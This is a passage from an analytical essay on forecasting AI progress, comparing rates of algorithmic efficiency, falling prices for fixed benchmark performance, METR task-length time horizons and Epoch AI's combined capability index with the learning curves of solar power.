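| Scher | Catching up with past scores, 2023–2025 | 16× (median) to 60× (mean) |

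For pretraining alone, 2–3× less compute each year for the same result is a reasonable central range at the scale of leading models. For a small, fixed compute budget, the rate seems more likely to be under 2×. The compute needed to match a past benchmark score probably falls much faster, perhaps by 10× or 20× a year, though the evidence is noisy. Forecasters using a simple model should state which of these rates they are forecasting, what performance level they hold fixed and how much compute the rate applies to.

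Algorithmic progress is hardest to estimate at the frontier with post-training included, which is the case most forecasters care about. Eli Lifland's *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* gives a best guess of 6.3× a year. Anson Ho's guess for Epoch AI is 10× a year, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×. Over five years, that range compounds to gains of between 32× and about 310 million×. Physical compute for the largest training runs would grow about 3,100-fold over the same period at its current rate. A forecast of effective compute that uses a single figure for algorithmic progress, such as 3× a year, therefore leaves out what is probably its largest uncertainty.

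Forecasters can also count some gains twice. Dario Amodei, by then head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that methods and efficiency were improving about 4× a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that this may include work that others count as growth in compute. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' peak speed, buys more chips, drops to 40% because the larger group is harder to coordinate, and then gets back to 60% through better programming. Its engineers might call that a 1.5× gain, but a forecaster who assumes the percentage stays constant has already counted it as growth in compute.

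Scale dependence is another problem for anyone who multiplies the compute and algorithm trends. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that compute and algorithms can be treated as interchangeable only if algorithmic progress doesn't depend on scale, and that to check this, researchers most need efficiency estimates at several scales. Gundlach and colleagues' 63% annual gain over LSTMs assumes that compute grows 4.1× a year, so the gain rises roughly as compute to the power of 0.35. If compute grew 5× a year, this effect alone would look like algorithmic progress of about 1.75× a year. If training budgets stopped growing and compute rose only with hardware price-performance, at 1.49× a year, the apparent progress would fall to about 1.15× a year.

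New inventions could make up the difference, but finding them may also take compute, as Brundage pointed out. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that the pace of algorithmic research depends on the compute available for experiments. A forecast that includes a slowdown in compute should therefore also assume slower algorithmic progress, at least in its pessimistic scenarios.

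## The price of a fixed level of AI performance

Cheaper chips and better algorithms both reduce the cost of running a model, so together they should lower the prices customers pay. To measure this effect, researchers choose a benchmark score and track the lowest price of any model that reaches it. Of the data series available for AI, this one is the most similar in form to dollars per watt. Researchers can compile it without guessing how companies trained their models, because sellers post their prices. These are usually quoted per million tokens, with a higher rate for text the model writes than for text it reads.

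A popular rule of thumb from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is that the cost of a given level of AI falls about 10× every 12 months (quoted in Willison, 2025). His example was a 150-fold drop in the price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. In Epoch AI's price data, the drop between those two models is only 5-fold. A 150-fold drop fits GPT-4o mini, a smaller and weaker model released in July 2024. The measured price drop therefore depends heavily on which models count as the same level.

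### One series from start to finish

In 2025, Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI set out a procedure for tracking the price of a fixed level of performance. They defined each model's price as the average of its input and output token prices, giving input three times the weight of output. They then sorted the models by release date, kept each one that reached the chosen score at a lower price than any earlier model had, and fitted a straight line to the logarithms of those prices.

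Take GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, and GPT-4's score of 33%. (Guessing would get about 25%, since each question has four options.) Six prices qualify:

| Date | Cheapest qualifying model | Score | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 33% | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | 36% | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 33% | $0.50 |
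| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | 53% | $0.12 |

In the fitted line, the natural logarithm of the price falls by 3.75 a year. Since e^3.75 is about 43, the price falls by a factor of roughly 43 a year, or halves about every ten weeks. Epoch AI reports a factor of 40, and the difference comes from rounding in the posted prices.

Six points don't determine the slope very well. Its standard error is about 1.06, so a 90% interval runs from 4.5× to 400× a year. Even that range assumes the errors are independent, which they won't be in a series of record lows. Farmer and Lafond's method for solar, which uses only the first and last prices, gives 26× a year.

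The prices also fall in jumps. Most of the decline happened between late February and early May 2024, and then the price hardly moved for seven months. A forecaster who fitted a line to the first five prices in May 2024 would have found a decline of 76× a year and forecast a December price of about 4 cents. The actual price was 12 cents. Farmer and Lafond's method, which starts from the latest price, would have given less than a cent. Starting from the latest price usually helps with solar and similar products, but here the latest price had just dropped far below the fitted line.

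### Moving the score

Repeating the calculation for higher scores on the same benchmark gives very different rates:

| Score to match | First model to reach it | Prices in the series | Length of the series | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | GPT-4 | 6 | 21 months | 40× |
| 50% | GPT-4 Turbo | 6 | 13 months | 46× |
| 53% | GPT-4o | 4 | 7 months | 870× |
| 56% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 8 months | 250× |

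Raising the required score from 50% to 53% makes the price appear to fall 19 times as fast. Three percentage points is about the standard error of a single model's score on this test. When Epoch AI and the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran the same models, their results differed by 2.9 points on average.

The 53% series depends on Phi 4, a small Microsoft model that scored exactly 53%. If it had scored 52%, the next qualifying models would have been DeepSeek-V3 at $0.48 and Gemini 2.0 Flash at $0.18, and the rate of price decline would have been about 150× a year.

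Across six benchmarks and many score levels, Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50. The fastest declines all began after January 2024, and using only prices from then on raised the median to 200. Epoch AI thought this suggested a recent acceleration but was unsure it would last. Short series are also more likely to show extreme rates, because one cheap model can account for most of the fall.

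### From the price of a token to the price of a task

The cost of an answer depends on both the price per token and the number of tokens used, and one model may need ten times as many tokens as another. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps, which customers also pay for, so Epoch AI left these models out of its 2025 analysis. For the other models, it checked the cost of running whole benchmarks and found declines similar to those in price per token, with the two rates differing by at most a factor of two.

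In *The Price of Progress*, Hans Gundlach and three co-authors at MIT included reasoning models and priced the whole test. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by its price at the time, recovering old prices from archived web pages. Their data run from April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted

log(price of running the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ logit(score) + β₂t

where logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s)). This transformation stretches the ends of the scale, so that going from 90% to 95% counts about as much as going from 50% to 68%. The coefficient β₂ gives the yearly change in price at a constant score. Because the equation pools every score, it can use many more models than a separate series for each score.

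Among models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, the cost of running GPQA Diamond fell by a factor of 5.3 a year (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5). On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, it fell by a factor of 11.7 a year (5.3 to 25.9). On SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repairs, the estimate is 4.7, but with only 13 data points the interval is wide enough (0.7 to 32) to include rising prices.

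The pooled equation uses one rate of price decline for all scores. When Gundlach and his co-authors split the models into bands by score, they estimated that prices on GPQA Diamond fell 31× a year in the highest band and 1.7× in the lowest. The pooled figure of 5.3× a year therefore averages over quite different rates, much like those Epoch AI found.

Epoch AI has since moved towards the lower numbers. Its *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) puts the fall at very roughly 5–10× a year, and warns that the 2025 analysis omitted reasoning models and was probably distorted by developers tuning models to the tests. In its example from FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini used some 43 million output tokens to score about 27% in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 used about 5 million to do the same that December. Token use fell almost ninefold but the total cost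 fell only threefold, which is equivalent to about 5× a year. The price per token must therefore have roughly tripled, even as the same score became cheaper to reach.

### Hardware, competition and algorithms

Gundlach and his co-authors divided the fall among three causes. They began with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies sell access to the same open model, so they have little room to charge much more than it costs to run. The trend in open models should therefore mostly reflect technology, and any faster fall among all models should reflect shrinking profit margins. They then removed the fall in the price of hardware, which they took to be 30% a year, and attributed the rest to algorithms:

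| Part of the yearly fall | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| Competition | 1.2× | 2.5× |
| Algorithms (the remainder) | 3.2× | 3.3× |
| Product of the three | 5.3× | 11.7× |

The estimated contribution of algorithms is similar on both benchmarks, but competition accounts for 9% of the fall in price on GPQA Diamond and 37% on AIME, measured in logarithmic terms. Profit margins don't depend on which questions a customer asks, so this difference probably reflects which models happened to be in each sample.

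The hardware step makes a small error by treating a 30% improvement in performance per dollar as a 30% fall in price. The cited source is titled *Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year*, and that improvement makes the same calculation 23% cheaper. Tadepalli does describe the hardware part as about 1.3×. With that figure, the algorithmic remainder on GPQA Diamond would be 3.5×, and with Epoch AI's current hardware trend of 1.49× a year it would be 3.1×. Both are well within the interval of 1.5× to 6.8×.

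The choice of models makes a larger difference. If the sample includes every open model instead of just the most cost-efficient ones, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score falls only 1.2× a year, slower than hardware prices alone. Gundlach and his co-authors suggest that many developers aim for things the benchmark doesn't measure, such as speed. That seems plausible, but it means the 3× figure describes the most cost-efficient models and is a poor guide to the typical one.

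### The average price and the lowest price

Economists typically use a hedonic index to track the prices of products that keep improving. The index regresses the prices of all products on sale against a measure of quality, then tracks how price changes at constant quality. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) applies this method to AI, using a capability scale built from many benchmarks as the measure of quality. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40% a year, a factor of 1.7 (95% interval roughly 10% to 59% a year).

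That is far slower than 5–10×. The hedonic index measures posted prices across the market, whereas the other studies track the cheapest model at each performance level. It also covers a later period and measures the price of tokens instead of tasks.

Statisticians measure price changes for most ordinary goods by following the same product over time. Applied to AI models, this method would show only about a seventh of the hedonic decline, because sellers seldom cut the price of an existing model. They release a better one at a similar price, so almost all the improvement comes when customers switch.

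Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, sorted models into price tiers and found that token prices halve every 1.10 years in the economy tier and every 1.55 years in the middle tier. Prices therefore fall by 47% and 36% a year, close to the hedonic figure. But the models within a tier also improve, so these series don't hold performance fixed.

### Prices in late 2026

Meta released Muse Ember, a small model for high-volume routine work, on November 9, 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Meta* lists it at 36 on the firm's Intelligence Index, a combined score on nine tests, at an average cost of $0.14 per task. Meta's larger Muse Spark 1.3 scores one point higher but costs $2.39 per task, about 17 times as much. Spark's blended token price is only 11 times Ember's, so Ember must also use fewer tokens or cheaper ones.

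Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 also scores 36, according to Mint's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Ember AI model* (2026). The article adds that Meta used its largest model, Muse Wonder Full, to help train Ember. Ember's low price thus depends on expensive work that Meta had already done, and may not cover any of that expense.

Even the price per million tokens depends on how the types of token are weighted. Ember costs $0.10 per million tokens of input, $0.50 for output and $0.004 for cached input. Artificial Analysis now gives cached input 70% of the weight, which suits agents that reread the same material at every step, and gets an average of $0.07. Epoch AI's 2025 method, which weighted input to output three to one, would give $0.20, compared with $0.07 for Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B in October 2024. By this comparison, the cheapest tokens have not become cheaper in two years, but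 they now come from a far more capable model.

The index has also changed. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Muse Spark 1.3 a score of 61 at $0.55 per task, using the model's second-highest reasoning setting. On the current version, the same model scores 37 on its highest setting and costs more than four times as much per task. A forecaster can't join the September and November figures into one series without running the old models on the new tests.

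Comparisons are easier within one version of the index. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) found four models with scores of about 51 that used between 94 and 141 million output tokens to complete it. Muse Spark 1.1 used the fewest tokens and cost $0.26 per task, while GPT-5.6 Luna used a third more but cost $0.21.

### Where the comparison with solar fails

Solar prices also include profit margins, but changes in margins affect the measured trend less over a long record. If a price war halved a product's price once without changing its cost, that alone would look like progress of about 1.5× a year in a 21-month series. Over the 43 years of solar prices from 1976 to 2019, the same halving would add 1.6% a year.

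AI companies compete on price. The venture capital firm a16z argued in 2024 that open models had reduced profit margins, and *Meta Sparks A Price War* describes Meta's paid models as an attempt to become the low-cost supplier. Some companies may be selling below cost to win customers. Epoch AI looked for but found no clear evidence on whether shrinking margins explained its price trends, which is unsurprising because companies keep their costs private.

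Watts can also be added together, so ten 100-watt panels produce roughly as much power as one 1,000-watt panel, and a single price per watt describes the whole market. But ten copies of a model that can't solve a problem usually can't solve it together, so the price of a 33% score gives little information about the price of a 90% score. Forecasters therefore need a separate price curve for each score.

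The falling price of a fixed level of performance soon stops mattering to most buyers. People buying solar panels still want watts, as they did in 1990, but few customers still want a model that gets a third of GPQA Diamond right. Gundlach and his co-authors found that the cost of running the best available model on their three benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, even as the cost of matching older models fell. These estimates rest on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark, but the direction seems clear. If each reasoning step costs a tenth as much but the next improvement takes 100 times as many steps, the best result costs 10 times as much.

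Some of the progress in scores comes from spending more on each answer. Among cost-efficient models, scores on GPQA Diamond rose by 1.30 logit units a year, but by only 0.68 when the cost per run was held constant. On AIME the difference was smaller, 2.6 logit units a year against 2.2 at constant cost.

Total spending can grow for the same reason. Wing's *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?*, from another venture capital firm, estimates that the price of a fixed level of capability fell 10× a year for four years, but notes that every layer of the industry had record revenue in 2026. Falling prices are therefore a poor guide to AI companies' revenue or electricity use.

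The price of a fixed level of performance is more useful to someone who already knows which task they want to automate. Epoch AI imagines a system that can first do a certain complex job for $50,000. If the price falls 10× a year, the same job costs $500 two years later, and if it falls 5× a year, the job costs $2,000. Either rate could turn an impractical system into a cheap one if the trend continues. Epoch AI suspects the trend may slow, because models below some size probably can't be good general agents however well developers train them, and distilled models tend to be brittle outside benchmarks.

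### Looking for a learning curve

These studies all relate prices to time, and few people seem to have tried carefully to fit Wright's law to AI instead. Some informal attempts call the yearly percentage fall in price a "learning rate", but the yearly fall equals the learning rate only if cumulative production doubles exactly once a year.

The first difficulty is choosing a measure of what AI companies produce. Tokens served would be the closest counterpart to watts installed, since companies presumably learn to serve models cheaply by serving them. But developers don't regularly publish totals, and a token from a 2022 chatbot isn't the same product as a token from a 2026 agent. Money invested is easier to estimate, but it is an input, and investors spend more partly because they expect prices to fall.

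Chips have the best data. Repeating the earlier estimate for chip prices with these price series, and with production growing as fast as either chip sales (2.5× a year) or the installed total (3.3×), gives these learning rates:

| Yearly fall in price | Learning rate if production grows 2.5× | Learning rate if it grows 3.3× |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7× (*The Price of Intelligence*) | 32% | 26% |
| 5.3× (*The Price of Progress*, GPQA Diamond) | 72% | 62% |
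| 40× (Epoch AI, GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond) | 94% | 88% |

Solar's learning rate is 20–24%. AI's could be slightly higher or almost four times as high, depending mostly on which price series is used. Counting chips also leaves out companies' experience in designing and training models. The decomposition in *The Price of Progress* suggests that most of the savings come from that experience.

As with solar, when production grows steadily, the data can't show whether prices fall because of accumulated production experience or simply with time. But growth in AI chip production has changed a little. Chip sales grew about 6× in 2023 and 2.5× a year afterwards, so under Wright's law prices should have started falling more slowly. Epoch AI's 2025 analysis found that they fell faster after January 2024, though its price series from that period are short, and the short series produce extreme slopes.

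The expected change is also too small to detect. Growth in the installed total slowed from an average of 3.3× a year to about 2.6× recently, much less than growth in sales slowed. Under Wright's law, a price that had been falling 10× a year would then fall 6.3× a year. Both rates are within the 90% interval that *The Price of Progress* estimates for GPQA Diamond from 19 months of prices.

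## Task length and combined scores: measuring capability itself

Every price series for AI has to fix a benchmark score, and a small change in that score can greatly change the measured trend. Solar forecasters don't have this problem, because a watt is the same from a 1976 panel as from a 2019 one, and two watts are twice as much as one.

Forecasters would like to measure AI capability on an interval scale, where one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one more degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has such a scale. Benchmark scores don't qualify. In the paper's example, if the task is making scientific breakthroughs, any success at all would be transformative, and a better success rate would matter much less. A higher score is fairly good evidence that one model is better than another, but it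 doesn't show how much better, and forecasters need to know that to tell whether progress is speeding up.

Benchmarks also stop being useful for forecasting quickly. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and leading models scored under 1%. By November, according to ARC Prize, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Forecasters in March had only near-zero scores to extrapolate from, and within eight months the best score had little room left to rise.

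Two organisations have tried to build scales that outlast any single test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take people. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score.

### Timing people to measure machines

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) starts by observing that AI agents seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with performing single ones. If so, longer tasks should be harder for them, and METR found that the time a task takes human experts strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it.

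METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task, and uses an expert's estimate where it has no reliable times. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve:

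ln(p / (1 − p)) = β (log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the length of the task, and the fit gives h and β. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The last step is to plot the logarithm of h against the release dates of successive leading models and draw a straight line through the points.

Suppose a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours, meaning it has even odds of completing a two-hour task, and its odds of success halve whenever task length doubles. Its odds are then 1 to 2 (33%) on a four-hour task, 2 to 1 (67%) on a one-hour task and 4 to 1 (80%) on a 30-minute task. Its 80% time horizon is therefore a quarter of its 50% horizon.

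The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an AI can work on its own, and agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person. A two-hour horizon means an AI succeeds about half the time across two-hour tasks as a group, but its chance on any one task can be far from 50%. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are those of a newcomer to the project, such as a freelance contractor. An employee who already knows the project would often need much less time.

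### How new tasks changed the trend

In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or 3.3× a year. It also noted that growth may have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months, but this was based on six models.

In January 2026, METR (2026) released new estimates on a revised set of tasks. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. The trend changed too:

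| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (3.6× a year) | 196 days (3.6× a year) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (4.6× a year) | 131 days (6.9× a year) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days (10× a year) | 89 days (17× a year) |

(The first row barely tests the new tasks, because METR kept its old estimates for the earliest models.)

The two sets of models mostly overlapped, and the trend changed because METR's estimates for individual models changed. On the original tasks, METR estimated a horizon of 5.4 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and 138 minutes for GPT-5, which is 26 times as long. On the revised tasks, the estimates are 3.5 and 214 minutes, a ratio of 61. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty and that the revised set is better overall. That seems likely, but a forecast that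 extends the trend still depends on METR's choice of tasks.

Long tasks are the weakest part of the measurement. The revised set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had timed people on only five of them. To locate a model's horizon, METR also needs enough tasks that the model fails. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes this problem with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that February. METR put the model's horizon at 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

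In November, METR released its next set of measurements, which covered public models, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR had added more open-ended tasks and much longer ones, some of whose times were again estimated. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months, or 10× a year.

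### Scoring the early extrapolations

These results make it possible to check what the earlier trends implied. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon in late November 2025, at 5.3 hours on the revised tasks. A year at each of the published rates gives:

| Trend | Doubling time | Implied horizon, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023, revised tasks | 131 days | 37 hours |
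| Since 2024, as commonly rounded in 2025 | 4 months | 43 hours |
| Since 2024, revised tasks | 89 days | 93 hours |

A working week is about 40 hours, so the two middle trends did well. The long-run trend gave about half the measured figure, and the fastest one gave more than twice as much. A METR employee made a forecast partly from the long-run trend, which implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. About a month later, the employee wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the forecast was much too conservative.

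The test is rough, though. "About a week" is a round number on a new set of tasks, and the starting point is also uncertain. The interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 2.8 to 12 hours, and if its true horizon was near the top, even the seven-month trend would have reached 40 hours.

Forecasts for later dates can't be checked yet. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* extended both trends to tasks that take one working month, or 167 hours. The four-month trend reached that length by the end of 2027 and the seven-month trend by the end of 2029. Going from 40 to 167 hours takes about two more doublings, which would happen by mid-2027 at the current pace. Even if growth slowed back to one doubling every seven months, tasks would reach 167 hours in early 2028, almost two years before the slower forecast's date.

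*METR Time Horizons*, by contrast, predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending and could no longer grow faster than everything else. The November measurements show no slowdown, but the forecast period has another year left.

### One ability for each model

Epoch AI's approach does without human times. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which assumes that each model m has a single ability C, and that each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α:

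score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope determines how fast scores rise as ability passes that point, and it is steep when the questions are all similarly hard.

The paper puts GPT-4's ability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, GPT-4 would score 23% and GPT-5 88%. On one with a difficulty of 4 and the same slope, they would score 0.1% and 2%, and it would be hard to tell them apart. Because a single benchmark separates models only within a limited range of ability, it soon stops being useful as models improve. A combined scale can keep measuring progress by using results from successive benchmarks.

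Ho and his co-authors fitted all the abilities, difficulties and slopes at once, by least squares, to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scores cover only a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark, but they overlap enough to compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Adding a constant to every ability and difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, and so would stretching the scale and shrinking the slopes to match. They therefore fixed the zero point and the unit arbitrarily, by setting WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. The fit did not use release dates or training compute.

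The ability of the leading models nevertheless rose along a fairly straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). When the researchers allowed the line to bend once, the best fit put the bend in April 2024, with growth of 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after. In a small hindcast, a line fitted to data up to September 2024 slightly underestimated the following year's progress, probably because reasoning models arrived just then.

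The bend is weaker evidence of acceleration than it looks. The same procedure detected acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in artificial data that had none, and the measured ratio of 1.95 fell just short of the paper's threshold of 2. METR's data show a similar change at about the same time, but they cover many of the same models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three measures, which rely heavily on programming and mathematics. It found none on a test called WeirdML V2, but it had only about a year of earlier data for that test. Developers can check answers in programming and mathematics automatically, so they can train models on them with reinforcement learning. Progress may have sped up much less in other fields.

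The trend may then have bent a second time. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes a METR investigation of Anthropic, which estimated that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (interval 1.3 to 3 times). That estimate includes models Anthropic had not released. Based on public models alone, one could still argue that the rate hadn't changed.

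One number can't describe a model completely. Claude models do better than their ability predicts on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves interpreting images, while Google's Gemini models tend to do the opposite. The weights are also partly accidental, since splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence. Other combined scores can rank models differently. Zvi reports in *AI #195* that in November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI but was three points behind on Artificial Analysis' index. A higher score may also reflect more compute, as the Atari records did.

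### A straight line and an exponential

METR's horizon grows exponentially and Epoch AI's ability score grows in a straight line, although both describe largely the same models. It might seem that one of them must have the wrong shape, but a little algebra removes the conflict. Write c for e^C and d for e^D. The ECI equation then becomes

score = 1 / (1 + (d/c)^α)

It predicts exactly the same scores as before, so no benchmark result could favour one version over the other. But if C rises by a constant amount each year, c multiplies by a constant factor. METR's equation can be rewritten in the same way:

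p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k), where k = β / ln 2

The horizon h corresponds to c, and task length corresponds to d. METR reports a quantity that grows by multiplication, while Epoch AI reports the logarithm of such a quantity.

The data agree with this reading. Ho and his co-authors fitted a line from ability to the logarithm of METR's horizon, using about 60% of the models the two data sets shared, and tested it on the rest. It explained 85% of the variation, with

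horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

By this formula, the 0.352 units a year before April 2024 correspond to a horizon growing 3.7× a year, almost exactly METR's long-run rate. The 0.689 units a year since then correspond to 13× a year. The formula has also continued to hold up. Starting from GPT-5's ability in August 2025 and adding 0.55 units a year gives an ability of about 3.36 in November 2026. That corresponds to a horizon of 41 hours, close to what METR is reported to have found.

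The paper forecasts an ability of about 4.4 for October 2028, which it translates into a horizon of 17 weeks (95% interval 2.6 to 30). But the formula gives about 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks of working around the clock or almost a year of 40-hour weeks. It is therefore worth checking which kind of week a forecast uses.

Whether AI progress looks exponential therefore depends partly on the scale used to measure it. Solar forecasts have less of this problem because people care about dollars and watts directly. METR's scale is appealing mainly because hours of human work are also meaningful to employers, but equal steps along it are not necessarily equally hard for a machine.

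In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They estimated from the data how difficulty rises with human time, rather than assuming a straight line against the logarithm of time. The resulting curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range were about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Their curve predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's method did.

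Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability for each model based on which tasks it solved, without converting that ability back into hours. After rescaling, these abilities were almost identical to the estimates from METR's method, and closer to them than the corrected horizons were. METR's chart may therefore measure general ability on software tasks well, but time horizons somewhat less well. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend.

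Their most important point for forecasting is that nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising in step with the logarithm of human time for tasks longer than about 30 hours, the longest METR had used. If the curve has another flat stretch, horizons could jump from a week to several months with little real improvement, and if it steepens, they could stall while models keep getting better. Several larger models of AI progress take the time horizon as an input, so this uncertainty carries over to them.

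### An S-curve and its ceiling

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), of the University of Pennsylvania, instead fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models released up to November 2025. Growth along an S-curve is fastest at the inflection point and then slows towards a ceiling. They found that the inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

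Their S-curve fits the data much more closely than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340, or typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. But they minimised errors in minutes, while METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon. An error of 5 minutes is trivial for GPT-5 but almost as large as GPT-4's whole horizon. Fitting in minutes gives nearly all the weight to the last few models, and any smooth curve looks fairly straight over such a short stretch. The S-curve also has an extra parameter, which helps it fit more closely.

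The curve implies a ceiling that can be checked against newer models. An S-curve of this kind is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, here June 2025. METR's estimates for the leading models on either side of that date were 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and 109 for Grok 4, so the ceiling is near 200 minutes. METR had already published an estimate of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which isn't among the 15 models, though the interval for that estimate extended down to 110. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in the same month as the preprint, and even the bottom of its interval, 5 hours, is well above the ceiling.

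Ge and colleagues put more weight on another model, in which the horizon is a product of two technologies:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

In this version, base ability and reasoning each follow an S-curve, with fitted inflection points in November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. Its projection stayed close to METR's until about July 2026 and then levelled off. It fitted better than a version with two exponentials, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that all of these comparisons used the same data as the fitting. The November 2026 measurements also count against this version, because the horizon had reached about a week rather than levelling off.

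Their broader argument is harder to test. They prove that a product of k S-curves, spaced evenly in time, first grows like e^(kx), because all k technologies are improving together. The growth rate drops by a step as each one levels off, and growth stops after the last. On this view, exponential progress lasts only as long as new breakthroughs keep arriving, which isn't guaranteed. That may well be right, but in the simplified version they analyse, growth slows from one breakthrough to the next, while measured growth got faster after 2024. A supporter can also always attribute continued growth to a new breakthrough, unless someone predicts when breakthroughs will come.

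METR's own reason for rejecting S-curves is that it has seen no slowing, and that the early part of an S-curve hardly constrains the ceiling. The algebra supports this. Long before the inflection point at time t₀, a curve with ceiling K and growth rate g is approximately

K e^(g(t − t₀))

Doubling K and moving t₀ later by one doubling time, ln 2 / g, leaves this expression unchanged. With a doubling time of four months, a ceiling 1,000 times as high moves the inflection point only 40 months later, and the data so far would look the same. For the same reason, METR's data can't rule out an S-curve either. They rule out only the ceilings that models have already passed. Baumgärtner found that S-curves for solar deployment were also too flexible to show when growth would end.

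### Benchmark hours and working hours

Other critics accept the trend line but doubt that it measures anything useful. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the people METR timed were a small and unrepresentative group and that the tasks were artificial. METR itself says that a program can score every task, that none involves working with other agents, and that mistakes carry a penalty in few of them. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people rather than a program judged the whole result.

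Until 2026 outsiders had little data on how agents did at ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) then reported how often its coding agents completed real research tasks on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

With each group of tasks placed at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, fitting METR's kind of curve to each pair of figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The horizon doubled roughly every five months, not much slower than METR's trend. But the October horizon is only about one-eighteenth of the working-week horizon on METR's tasks.

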